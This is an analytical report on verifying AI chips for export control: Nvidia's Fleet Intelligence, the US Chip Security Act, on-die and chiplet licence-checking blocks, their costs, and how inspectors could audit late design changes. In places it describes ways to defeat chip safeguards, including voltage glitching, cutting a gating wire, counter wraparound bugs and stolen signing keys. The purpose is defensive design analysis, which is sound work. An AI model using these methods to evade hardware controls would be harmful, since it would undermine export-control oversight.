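Nvidia already uses some of these functions in a service called Fleet Intelligence. It introduced the service in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the health of GPU fleets and released it for general use in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that sends readings from their servers to Nvidia's cloud but cannot change the servers' settings. The service checks each supported GPU's firmware daily or on demand.

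Before the software's release, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. PC Guide compares its expected accuracy to that of an IP address lookup, which usually identifies the country but not the building. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will check locations for government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

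The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list a location field and inventory reports that Nvidia can sign. The signature shows that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia issued it, but not that the location is correct. Customers can have machines removed from the service automatically after a long period offline. Those machines still appear in the reports, which helps auditors because a chip that goes offline may have been moved.

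On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The service will let them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

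Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is enough to show the software works at scale, but Nvidia's own cloud fleet alone has hundreds of thousands. The announcement did not give a start date or specify how many of the GPUs covered were Blackwell or Rubin chips, the only ones on which the service offers attestation. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

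Some buyers have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A smuggler has no such incentive and can leave the program uninstalled. Nvidia couldn't respond by switching off the chips, because the software only monitors them, as Tom's Hardware points out.

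### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks a legal requirement rather than a supplier's condition. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would require the Commerce Department, within one year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days.

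The mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site also qualify. Commerce chooses which to require, but only from techniques that are feasible at the time. The first deadline therefore does not force any company to change a chip. The Act would also require a rule, within the same year, for reporting failed checks and signs of tampering.

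A later stage of the Act could require hardware changes. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and the stronger one might not come until December 2030. Manufacturers would have time to make new masks, and probably to complete a new design. But a gating hook that disables a chip may go further than Congress intends. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and left measures such as throttling to a feasibility study.

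By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passage. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations said the Act had changed little, but the final text was not yet public. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

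The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia took a different position in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

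Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence. But it fits what Nvidia has done since. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, also quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that suggest a modest project. The institute estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million, the work could take as little as six months, and the 100 to 500 servers needed would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

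The industry's objection is stronger when the chip's owner is hostile. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can estimate the location of chips whose owners cooperate, but not how often the check would fail or raise false alarms if thousands of owners tried to defeat it. Trade associations wanted validation at global scale before any mandate, and the Center for AI Safety replies that nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it first. Starting with one group of customers, as Nvidia plans, could provide some of the missing evidence.

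The Act would reveal where chips are but would not stop diverted ones from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to the news site Infobae. The bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from booting. Such a law would need something like the licence check described above, and it would give manufacturers a reason to add the hook if firmware alone could not stop the chip.

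### Objections to relying on existing hardware

A licence system built on one security processor has a single point of failure. One firmware flaw could affect every chip of the same design, and anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could approve firmware without the licence check. Verification by another company does not fully remove the dependence on the manufacturer. Intel offers a service that can verify Nvidia GPUs locally, but according to its documentation, the verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

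Petrie and Aarne propose requiring several parties to approve each update to a guarantee processor. A manufacturer could apply the same rule to licence firmware, so that one stolen key would not be enough to approve an update. If the boot ROM recognises only one key, however, the manufacturer would have to enforce the rule inside its own signing process or change the ROM. Updates can fix a known firmware flaw, but an attacker who already controls a chip can refuse them.

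Physical attack is a more serious problem. An attacker can make the chip accept firmware it should reject by briefly disturbing the supply voltage just as the chip checks a signature. CNAS warns that commercial security features generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to secure these features adequately, much longer than the six months suggested for basic location checks.

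One common defence is to repeat the signature check. Suppose, for illustration, that a voltage glitch defeats one check in 1% of attempts and the attacker can try once a second. Breaking in would then take under two minutes on average. A second independent check would cut the chance to 0.01% and raise the average time to almost three hours, which is not enough if the attacker can keep trying. Tamper-evident seals and inspections can also help, because someone who wants to run 10,000 stolen accelerators has to modify many boards without leaving marks. But they do little about chips that inspectors can't visit, such as those in a secret data centre.

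A fault in the boot ROM is hard to repair because the ROM runs before any firmware that could correct it. New metal masks can correct the ROM program in later chips, as they did for Raspberry Pi's RP2350, but not in chips already sold. Accelerator makers can reduce the risk by keeping the ROM program small and putting the licence check in firmware they can update. If a fault appears anyway, the licensing authority can stop issuing licences to the affected stepping. But this would mostly hurt honest owners, because an attacker who exploits the fault can run firmware that skips the licence check.

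Closed firmware requires users to trust its maker, even if nobody attacks it. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having, according to TRT World. Publishing the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program helps customers see what their servers send, but that program runs on the host computer and is not the GPU's firmware. Attestation does not remove the need for trust either, because Nvidia writes both the firmware and the reference values used to check it.

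Nvidia could put the licence check in a small, separate piece of firmware, publish its source code and let outsiders confirm that the code compiles to exactly the file installed on the chip. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have mathematically proved that some of its security logic meets a specification, a process called formal verification. Neither step would reveal a hidden function elsewhere in the GPU, so a treaty party that distrusts Nvidia would still want its own audit of the chip.

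## Reserving room in advance, or putting the block on a separate die

New firmware cannot add connections or bandwidth that a chip's designers left out, and new metal masks cannot add transistors. A company that expects a rule on AI chips, but does not yet know what the rule will require, can prepare before tape-out. It can build a complete verification block and leave it switched off, set aside transistors for a later block, or include logic that it can reprogram after sale. It can also put the block on another die in the package, without changing the main computing die.

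### A complete block, switched off

Engineers design and test a dormant block like any other part of the chip, then add an enable signal that a fuse or signed firmware controls. While the signal is off, the block receives no clock and the logic around it ignores its output.

At the H100's average density, one licence-checking block of 17,000 gates would take up about 0.0007 square millimetres, less than a millionth of the die. Petrie's 10,000 copies would take up about 7 square millimetres. Stopping the clock removes nearly all the power used in switching, but cutting the leakage requires a separate power switch.

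After manufacture, only firmware and stored settings can change, so a block built to check licences can never inspect a training run, even if a later agreement requires it. Its cryptography may also become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, which a hard-wired elliptic-curve circuit does not provide.

If the company can set the fuse only in the factory, it has to decide whether to enable the block before it sells each chip. If firmware can enable the block later, anyone who steals the signing key and gets their own firmware installed can enable it too. The thief could then withhold licences and stop the chips.

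### An island of configurable filler cells

A company that wants to wait for the text of an agreement can reserve a block of uncommitted transistors on the chip. With the 75% area penalty that Shah measured, and the resulting area doubled to leave room for wiring, a block for 17,000 gates would be a square about 50 micrometres wide. It would use almost no power until new metal connected its transistors.

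The reserved island's position matters more than its size. An island beside the link controllers could later hold a circuit that limits traffic between chips, but it would be a poor place to check memory. Before tape-out, engineers should run wires to the island from the signals that a later block might monitor or control, and prepare the clock, scan-chain and wiring connections that any late block needs.

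The island of spare transistors can become any digital circuit that fits, but only in chips made with new metal masks, so nobody can activate it remotely in a chip already sold. The main opportunity for misuse is at the factory, where someone who altered the mask data could turn the transistors into a hidden circuit.

### A region of programmable logic

An embedded FPGA is a block of reconfigurable logic inside an otherwise fixed chip. It consists mainly of lookup tables, flip-flops and programmable switches. A four-input lookup table stores 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can compute any function of four signals. A file called a bitstream fills the tables and sets the switches. Embedded FPGAs are commercially available, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has evaluated products from four vendors (NSA, 2023).

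Schiavone, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Arnold*, measured an embedded FPGA on a working 22 nm microcontroller. The FPGA's 6,018 lookup tables and 4,096 flip-flops take up 4 square millimetres, 78% of the chip's effective area. It leaks 2.2 milliwatts at 0.8 volts, or 0.37 milliwatts in a sleep mode that preserves its configuration. A simple counter ran at up to 475 MHz, but a circuit that exchanged data with the rest of the chip reached only 127 MHz.

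Either speed is enough to check a licence. If one lookup table replaces six gates, which is an assumption, a 9,000-gate block would fill about a quarter of this FPGA. The paper also lists another team's 16 nm version, with 8,800 larger lookup tables in 1 square millimetre, although the counts in a footnote add up to only 7,216. At the lower count and the same six-gate ratio, a 17,000-gate block would need about 0.4 square millimetres. That is more than 500 times the area of the same gates in fixed logic on an H100, though part of the difference comes from the older 16 nm process.

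The overhead is much smaller if designers make only part of a circuit programmable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University moved three settings of a GPS code generator into a small embedded FPGA. This increased the circuit's power and area by about 40% each, with the area growing from 0.096 to about 0.133 square millimetres. A licence-checking block could similarly keep its signature circuit fixed and leave its rules programmable.

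*ECOLogic* reports that six circuits ran at about 90% of their fixed-logic speed on average, because their critical parts stayed in fixed logic. Its area figures are not usable, because it gives 7,219 square millimetres for its design, more than eight times the area a lithography machine can expose at once.

*REDACTOR* (2025) is closer to the present problem because it puts embedded FPGAs inside neural-network accelerators. It takes the designs as far as placement and routing and reports reasonable overhead. The embedded FPGAs are meant to prevent copying, since the chip does not work until an authorised user loads the correct bitstream.

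Ready-made FPGA layouts may not be available for the newest processes. The most advanced one that Schiavone and colleagues list, as of 2020, was for 7 nm. Designers can instead build an FPGA from standard cells, which is easier to move to a new process but performs worse.

Programmable logic is the most flexible of the three reserves and the easiest to misuse, because anyone who can load a bitstream can change what the region does. The security subsystem would have to check each bitstream's signature. But Petrie and Aarne note that outsiders can audit an FPGA's configuration, and that its regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot.

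### Patching and monitoring finished chips

Programmable logic can affect only the signals that designers have connected to it. Researchers have mostly studied such connections for repairing bugs after sale, as Dharavathu did in *Towards Reconfigurable Hardware for In-field Hardware Bug Patches* (2024). *A Move Towards a Hardware Patch* describes a circuit closer to a verification block, which enforces security policies and can be upgraded in the field.

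Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Patchability Quantification for IP-Level Hardware Patching Designs*, explain how patching logic connects to the rest of a design. Designers replace a wire with a multiplexer that passes on either the original signal or one from the patching logic. Other wires let that logic detect when to intervene. To limit traffic between chips, the patching logic could watch a transfer counter and override the signal that starts a transfer.

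They also score how much control a set of connections gives. A signal scores 1 if the patching logic can set it freely and 0 if it has no influence. Consider an AND gate whose inputs have scores A and B, and suppose an uncontrolled input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The patching logic controls the output if it controls both inputs, or if it controls one while the other happens to be 1. The output's score is therefore

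AB + ½[A(1 − B) + B(1 − A)] = (A + B)/2.

Controlling one input gives a score of one half, but it is always enough to force the output to 0, which is all a gating hook has to do. A company that only wants to block a function can therefore use fewer connections than it would expect from the score.

Choosing which signals to connect is still difficult. Liu and colleagues tested several sets of connections on a module that locks control registers. One set achieved 0.9 on their normalised scale with 65% fewer resources than connecting every signal except the output. Another set included control signals that looked useful, but it could not address many of the weaknesses they considered. Liu and colleagues had a list of known weaknesses, whereas a company preparing for an unwritten agreement would have to guess which signals will matter.

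Monitoring can also take more logic than a small region provides. *A small and adaptive coprocessor for information flow tracking in ARM SoCs* (2018) describes a monitor that tracks data through programs on a 667 MHz processor. The monitor used 20.4% of a separate FPGA, which is nearly 11,000 lookup tables if that percentage refers to lookup tables. A second security policy would need another 4,095. Even without the second policy, the monitor is too large for the FPGA on the 22 nm microcontroller, and an accelerator moves far more data than the processor it tracked.

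### Which other die could hold the block

Petrie and Aarne list seven technical options for flexHEG. Two use existing security features, and the other five are a new network interface, a modified memory stack, a dedicated chiplet (a small separate die), a peripheral device, and measurement cores on the accelerator whose results another machine checks. They also suggest building the guarantee processor into another die in the package. The input/output die, which some accelerators use for their external links, is a natural candidate.

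| Position | Signals it sees | How an owner might bypass it | What needs a new design and qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input/output die | Link traffic and, on some products, memory traffic | Difficult if the compute die has no other connections | Input/output die and package |
| Base die of a memory stack | Reads and writes in that stack | Encrypt data on the compute die, or keep it there | Base die, memory stack and package |
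| Dedicated chiplet | Only what the compute die sends it | Cut its connection, if the accelerator works without it | Chiplet, package wiring and package |
| Network interface | Traffic between servers, and memory if the accelerator allows direct reads | Replace it, or use only links that avoid it | Interface chip, board and network |
| Plug-in management module | Power use and board status | Feed it false readings | Module and server |

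For the first three positions, the new die needs its own tape-out, and the compute die can stay the same only if the physical connections and signals still match. The manufacturer must then retest the whole package for electrical faults, heat and reliability, because testing only the new die could miss problems such as the reported warping of Blackwell's package.

The base die connects a stack of memory dies to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne favor putting the verification block there, partly because one stack design can serve several accelerators. The block could take snapshots of memory and recompute random samples of the work. But an H100 spreads its data over five stacks, so each block would have access to only part of a model. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that memory stacks had little or no programmable logic, though major suppliers were trying to add it.

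A dedicated chiplet suits some tasks better than others. Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, model the cost of attaching a die as

(C + A) / Yⁿ,

where C is the cost of the die, A is the cost of assembly, Y is the chance that one connection bonds correctly, and n is the number of connections. If Y were 99.999%, a chiplet with 1,000 connections would bond correctly 99% of the time, but one with 10,000 would do so only 90% of the time. (These values are illustrative.) The formula leaves out the cost of the good dies that a failed bond might waste, which could be high in an accelerator.

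Cryptographic circuits need a lot of logic but few connections, while monitors need the reverse. Aghanoury and colleagues also simulated delays of two and eight clock cycles, and concluded that frequent events should be handled on the main die but rare ones could be handled on a separate chiplet. A licence check is rare and needs few connections, so it fits a chiplet well, unlike inspecting memory traffic. In their model, chiplets became cheaper than a single die once a company made more than six variants of a design, but the smallest system was only 20 square millimetres.

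A chiplet that is not on a necessary data path can observe the accelerator but cannot stop it. The compute die would need gating logic that blocks operation when the chiplet stops replying. Without that logic, a smuggler could also divert compute dies before packaging and package them without the chiplet.

The network interface is the easiest part for another company to replace, and Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon already uses its own in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. However, the 72 Blackwell accelerators in such a rack communicate over faster internal links that bypass the interface, so it could not monitor the traffic between them if an owner trained a model on a single rack. The interface is more useful for monitoring large runs, such as Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, because their traffic has to cross the wider network.

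Encryption between blocks would keep an attacker from reading or altering data in transit, but the computation it needs depends on which traffic is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing capacity, compared with about 3% for links between accelerators and 11% for memory traffic. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load.

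### Paying now or changing the chip later

QuickLogic, which sells embedded FPGAs, compares them to insurance and claims that avoiding one respin pays for the logic "many times over". Whether that is true depends on how likely a respin is and what else the reserved area could be used for. The expected cost is U + pL, where U is the cost before tape-out, p is the probability that a rule will require the block while the chip is in production, and L is the later cost of adding or activating it.

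The example below uses earlier estimates of gate density and mask prices. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

- The company sells 2 million accelerators at $30,000 each. The die is full, so each square millimetre given up reduces a chip's value by about $37.
- The block has 17,000 gates. The dormant version has twice its minimum area to allow for wiring, and the FPGA region covers 0.5 square millimetres.
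- Design and testing before tape-out cost $5 million for the dormant block, $2 million for the island and $10 million for the FPGA.
- Adding the block later costs $60 million with no reserve, including a full mask set, and $20 million with the island. Activating the dormant block or programming the FPGA costs $5 million.
- If the rule also halts sales until the block is ready, the company loses another $200 million with no reserve and $100 million with the island.

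| Reserve | Cost before tape-out | Later cost if sales continue | Expected cost at p = 20% | Expected cost if the rule halts sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60 million | $12 million | $52 million |
| Dormant block | $5.1 million | $5 million | $6.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Configurable island | $2.2 million | $20 million | $6.2 million | $26.2 million |
| Embedded FPGA | $46.9 million | $5 million | $47.9 million | $47.9 million |

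If sales continue, the island pays for itself when the probability of a rule exceeds about 6%, and the dormant block when it exceeds about 9%. The threshold for the FPGA is 85%, almost entirely because it displaces computing logic. If the die had room to spare and extra area cost only $0.37 per square millimetre to make, the FPGA's expected cost would fall to about $11.4 million, slightly less than the expected cost of having no reserve.

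The dormant block looks cheap partly because the example assumes it will meet the rule. If the chance of that were only 50%, its expected cost would rise to $11.6 million with continued sales, and the island would be the better choice. But the island cannot help with chips already sold, and a government may care more about those chips than the manufacturer does. Some dormant designs are also expensive. Petrie's 10,000 blocks, at 17,000 gates each, would take up 0.85% of the chip, worth about $510 million over the same production run.

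### Whether buyers would trust the chip

The example also leaves out sales lost to distrust. If a dormant control circuit drove away 0.1% of buyers, the company would lose $60 million in revenue, as much as the respin it wanted to avoid would cost. Buyers have reason to worry, since Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor in flexHEG itself and use it to disable accelerators or introduce subtle errors.

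*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open design that can work without a network connection and never sends information out without the owner's permission. Owners could compile the firmware from public source code. Several parties would have to sign each update, as in their later report.

Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but makes updates easier to block. With five parties and three required signatures, three parties must agree to approve an update, and three must refuse to block one. If four signatures are required, two parties can block any update. That would be serious if chips stopped working without regular updates, which Petrie and colleagues suggest might be due every three months.

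They propose letting owners return to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, such as a limit on the number of connected accelerators. This would protect owners from a shutdown and from increasingly strict rules, but it would also let them escape any later rule that went beyond the minimum, even one the parties had properly agreed to.

An open design reassures buyers only if the chip matches it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the published design. The comparison is more practical for a separate die, because its maker can publish the whole die's layout without revealing the accelerator's layout. A configurable island avoids part of the problem, because chips sold before the respin contain no control circuit that anyone could activate.

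## Checking a late change to a security feature

A company that adds a verification block late has to show that the edited chip still works and that the block resists attack. Under an international agreement, a government that distrusts the company must also be able to confirm both. Engineers have good methods for showing that a chip works but weaker ones for judging its security, and some of what a foreign government would need is still being researched.

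### Whether the edited chip still works

In regression simulation, engineers rerun a large set of simulated tests after each change to find out whether it broke anything that used to work. Once an equivalence check has shown that a gating hook changes nothing while it permits transfers, they can skip many of these runs because the old tests would give the same results.

The new tests should cover what happens when the hook blocks transfers and when permission changes. Firmware might revoke permission in the middle of a transfer, or the chip might go to sleep with the link open and wake with it closed. In a large training run, accelerators wait for one another's results, so one closed link could stall them all. The software managing the run must be able to distinguish a closed link from a broken one.

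An equivalence check also does not cover physical effects. New wires slow some signals and interfere with nearby ones, so engineers have to check timing and supply voltage again even if the logic is proven correct. There seems to be no published list of the checks a company must repeat after an ECO, so the table gives an engineering judgement based on what each edit changes.

| Check | After adding a gating hook | After adding a licence-checking block |
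|---|---|---|
| Regression simulation | Link tests with permission off or changing | Tests of the new block and of every unit it can halt |
| Timing | The affected section, at all rated temperatures and voltages | The same, plus the new clock branch and the signals that cross to it |
| Supply voltage | The area around the edit | The same, plus the surge when halted logic restarts |
| Factory test | A few new scan patterns | Patterns for hundreds of flip-flops, and a test of the random-number source |
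| First silicon | The link at power-on, at full speed and after sleep | The same for each controlled unit, plus forged, late and reused licences |

Making the chip testable can weaken the block. The factory has to open the hook to test the link behind it, so it needs a test mode that grants permission without a licence. The company may also want an override so it can still sell the chips if the hook is stuck closed. Anyone who can activate either can defeat the hook. A safer override would be a fuse that the factory can blow only before sale, but inspectors would then have to know the state of each chip's fuse.

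### How often first silicon succeeds

The best-known figures on design faults come from a survey that Siemens runs every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Many participants designed processors, GPUs or AI accelerators, so the results should apply better to accelerators than those of a general chip survey.

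Only 5% of the 320 custom-chip participants (about 16 people) reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a post by Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification. In a sample of this size, chance alone could move a 5% result by about 2.4 points in either direction, so it does not explain a fall of more than nine points.

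The longer trend is less certain because Siemens changed how it recruited survey participants in 2024. The figure was about 32% in 2020, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends with a Focus on Factors of Silicon Success*, and 24% in the 2022 survey. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against treating results from before and after the change as measurements of the same population.

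The share of projects running late also rose, from 66% in 2022 (Siemens, *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*) to 75% in 2024 (Semiconductor Engineering, *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). In its summary of the 2026 results, Siemens says only that most projects were late.

Logic and functional errors were still the leading cause of respins in 2024, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, which reports on that year's 597 survey responses. Their share was stable or falling, while errors in yield, reliability, safety and security were becoming more common. The survey first asked about security and safety flaws in 2020, when security flaws contributed to 10% of respins and safety flaws to 11%. For 2026, Foster adds firmware, power, clocking and timing to the list of contributors and warns against blaming any one of them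 for the decline in first-time-right designs.

Adding a verification block late changes the chip's specification, and such changes may be a common cause of respins. Frank Schirrmeister, an executive at Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey came from design errors due to changes in the specification. That is his reading of the data, and Clarke does not single out such changes in the summary. Schirrmeister also said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a low rate of first-silicon success partly reflects deliberate choices.

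If the survey applies to accelerators, almost every design will have at least one respin in which a verification block could be added. The block is better added in an early respin. If a company adds it in what would have been the final stepping and it is faulty, the company has to buy more masks and wait another 11 to 18 weeks for chips, even with wafers held before the first metal layer. Companies that design accelerators for their own data centres may need respins more often. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that the decline in first-silicon success was especially pronounced among firms that used to buy their chips, including the largest cloud companies.

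### What an equivalence check misses

An equivalence check proves that the netlist does what the RTL describes, so it doesn't catch a security mistake in the RTL itself. Suppose a licence-checking block counts down the seconds left on a licence with a 22-bit counter and, by mistake, keeps subtracting after it reaches zero. The netlist has the same bug, so the check passes, but the counter wraps round to 4,194,303 and gives the owner nearly seven more weeks of use without a licence.

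Engineers can look for such mistakes with formal property checking, in which they state a rule and software searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. The software will find this mistake only if they require that the allowance never rises without a valid licence. The more obvious rule, that no work starts while the allowance is zero, holds even in the faulty circuit, because work restarts only after the counter has wrapped.

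An equivalence check can also pass a circuit that has lost a security protection. Petrie recommends giving each block several copies of its usage counter, so that an attacker cannot unlock it by altering one. The copies always hold the same value in normal operation, so synthesis software may merge them as redundant. The smaller circuit is logically equivalent to the original, but an attacker who alters the merged counter can unlock the block. Engineers can set the software to preserve the copies, but they might forget when under pressure to save spare cells or fix timing.

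A block that is correct by itself can still be insecure once it is on the chip. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product may fail when hardware, firmware and workloads interact, even if a block is correct and its formal properties pass. With a verification block, for example, a recovery routine could reset the link controller and leave the link open.

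### One wire or thousands of blocks

A licence-checking block needs about 9,000 gates to check a signature, but it can send the result over a single wire. If engineers have to place the block wherever there are enough spare cells, that wire may run a long way to the logic it controls. An attacker can bypass the signature check by cutting the wire and connecting the far end to a permanent 1.

Petrie's thousands of distributed blocks avoid this. Their security transistors sit right beside the transistors they control, so any edit risks damaging the chip. Petrie also points out that most common ion-beam tools can't resolve the features of processes below 7 nm. Small feature size protects a late block less, because long wires usually run in the upper metal layers, where they are much wider.

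The difference matters most to someone who wants to unlock many chips. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars and a goal of using at least 10,000 chips. Suppose an edit takes ten minutes once the package is open and works without damaging the chip 99% of the time.

| | One wire to cut | 1,000 blocks to disable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time per chip | 10 minutes | About 7 days |
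| Machine time for 10,000 chips | 69 days | 190 years |
| Chips that survive | 99% | About 1 in 23,000 |

The advantage disappears if the blocks share a signal that can disable all of them. A shared reset or test-mode wire could do this, and engineers are likely to reuse such wires late in a design because few routing tracks are free. Petrie's proposed audit of the layout should therefore look for these shared wires as well as for computing paths that bypass the blocks.

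A gating hook added late could still avoid depending on one wire if engineers put permission bits at several places in the link controller, each with its own timer and its own connection to the security processor. This might take a few hundred gates and several dozen flip-flops, and flip-flops may be scarce near the link. An attacker would then need perhaps five edits instead of one, which is still far fewer than a thousand.

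### How long an independent evaluation takes

There seems to be no published estimate of how long outside experts would need to evaluate a verification block on an accelerator. The closest is CNAS's estimate of 18 months to 4 years to make existing chip security features adequate, which includes improving the features as well as testing them. A schedule for adding a late block that omits outside evaluation is therefore too short by an unknown amount.

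The record of existing security features suggests that a few weeks would not be enough to check a late change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. It also reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which protects keys, despite its high security certification.

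Academics said in interviews that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia told researchers it had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that do have one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw.

The iPhone's secure boot improved through years of attacks and repairs. Jailbreaks, which get around it, were common in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. A block added in a respin would not have gone through that process.

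Evaluators can review RTL before any chip exists, but they need real chips to try voltage glitches or check whether power use leaks secret data. If they start only when the new stepping arrives and find a serious flaw in the wiring, the company needs another respin and the evaluators have to test again.

Evaluating a standard block in advance would be quicker. Baker and colleagues list well-vetted, open-source designs for chip security features among the main research needs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, because of long lead times, research cannot wait until governments want to use these mechanisms. If experts had already attacked a standard licence-checking block on a test chip, they would only need to evaluate its connection to each new accelerator. When the block is added late, however, that connection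 is likely to be the weakest part, and building the block from scattered spare cells would give it a new layout on every chip.

### What foreign inspectors would need

A company can convince itself with its own files and its own software. Inspectors from a rival country have to assume that the files might be false or that the factory might have made something else. To approve a late change, they would need to follow it from the code to the chips in use:

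1. They read the RTL of the block and of every circuit that can affect the signals it controls.
2. They run their own equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist, and their own comparison of the netlist with the layout.
3. They compare the layout with the mask data, allowing for the mask maker's corrections.
4. They choose finished chips at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare images of the layers with the layout.
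5. They check each chip's identity against a record of its stepping, fuse settings and firmware.

Baker and colleagues describe matching a scanned chip to its design code as an unsolved research problem. The matching is easier if the company hands over the netlist and the layout, because inspectors can then check one step at a time. But those files contain some of the company's most valuable secrets.

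If inspectors have already approved the previous stepping, they can start with the changes. A metal-only respin keeps the old base-layer masks, so software can compare the two layouts and list the differences in the metal. The list may be long. In Shah's test, one metal layer had more than half a million differences. A gating hook would change far less, which is a reason to prefer one when inspectors have little time. The inspectors would still have to image some chips to confirm that the base layers had not changed.

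To protect the company's secrets, the comparison could run on computers that both sides control. Baker and colleagues propose such trusted clusters for checking AI workloads. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected side limits what information leaves the room. The same arrangement could compare chip layouts and release only the result, though Baker and colleagues do not propose this use.

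The number of chips to image depends on how many might be altered. If a fraction f of all chips is altered and inspectors image n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10,000 out of 2 million chips (0.5%) were altered, inspectors would need to image 598 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. At $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost about $18 million, plus the cost of imaging. The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from all 2 million chips, but chips in a secret data centre would never be in the sample.

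A dishonest manufacturer would be easier to catch if it altered a whole production run, because a changed mask prints the same change on every wafer that uses it. Inspectors might need to check only a few chips from each batch. They would need to image the metal layers as well as the transistors, because a change to the metal alone can disable a block.

### Approving a stepping instead of a product

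Any company that can add a verification block with new metal masks can also disable one that way. Disabling a block is easier because it may only require moving one connection from the permission bit to a constant 1, while adding a block requires spare gates, wiring tracks and timing slack. The company could make the change on wafers it has held back, as quickly as any other metal-only respin.

Thousands of distributed blocks give little protection against the company that makes the chip, because it can edit all of them in the layout and print the result on every chip. They protect much better against chip owners and thieves, who would have to edit each block on each chip with an ion beam.

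Inspectors should approve a specific stepping rather than a product name. Raspberry Pi sold the A2 and A4 steppings of the RP2350 under the same name, although their boot ROMs differed, so an approval for "the RP2350" would have covered both. Checking the stepping number alone isn't enough either, because a company could change a mask without changing the number. Software usually reads the number from a register set by the chip's wiring, so an altered chip can carry the same number as an approved one.

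A stronger approval would specify the permitted fuse settings and firmware versions, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the mask data, a short number that changes if any part of the data changes. The manufacturer would record which chips came from which masks and put the stepping in the certificate that each chip uses for attestation. Inspectors could then look up any chip they find in a data centre and use the images of sampled chips to check the records.

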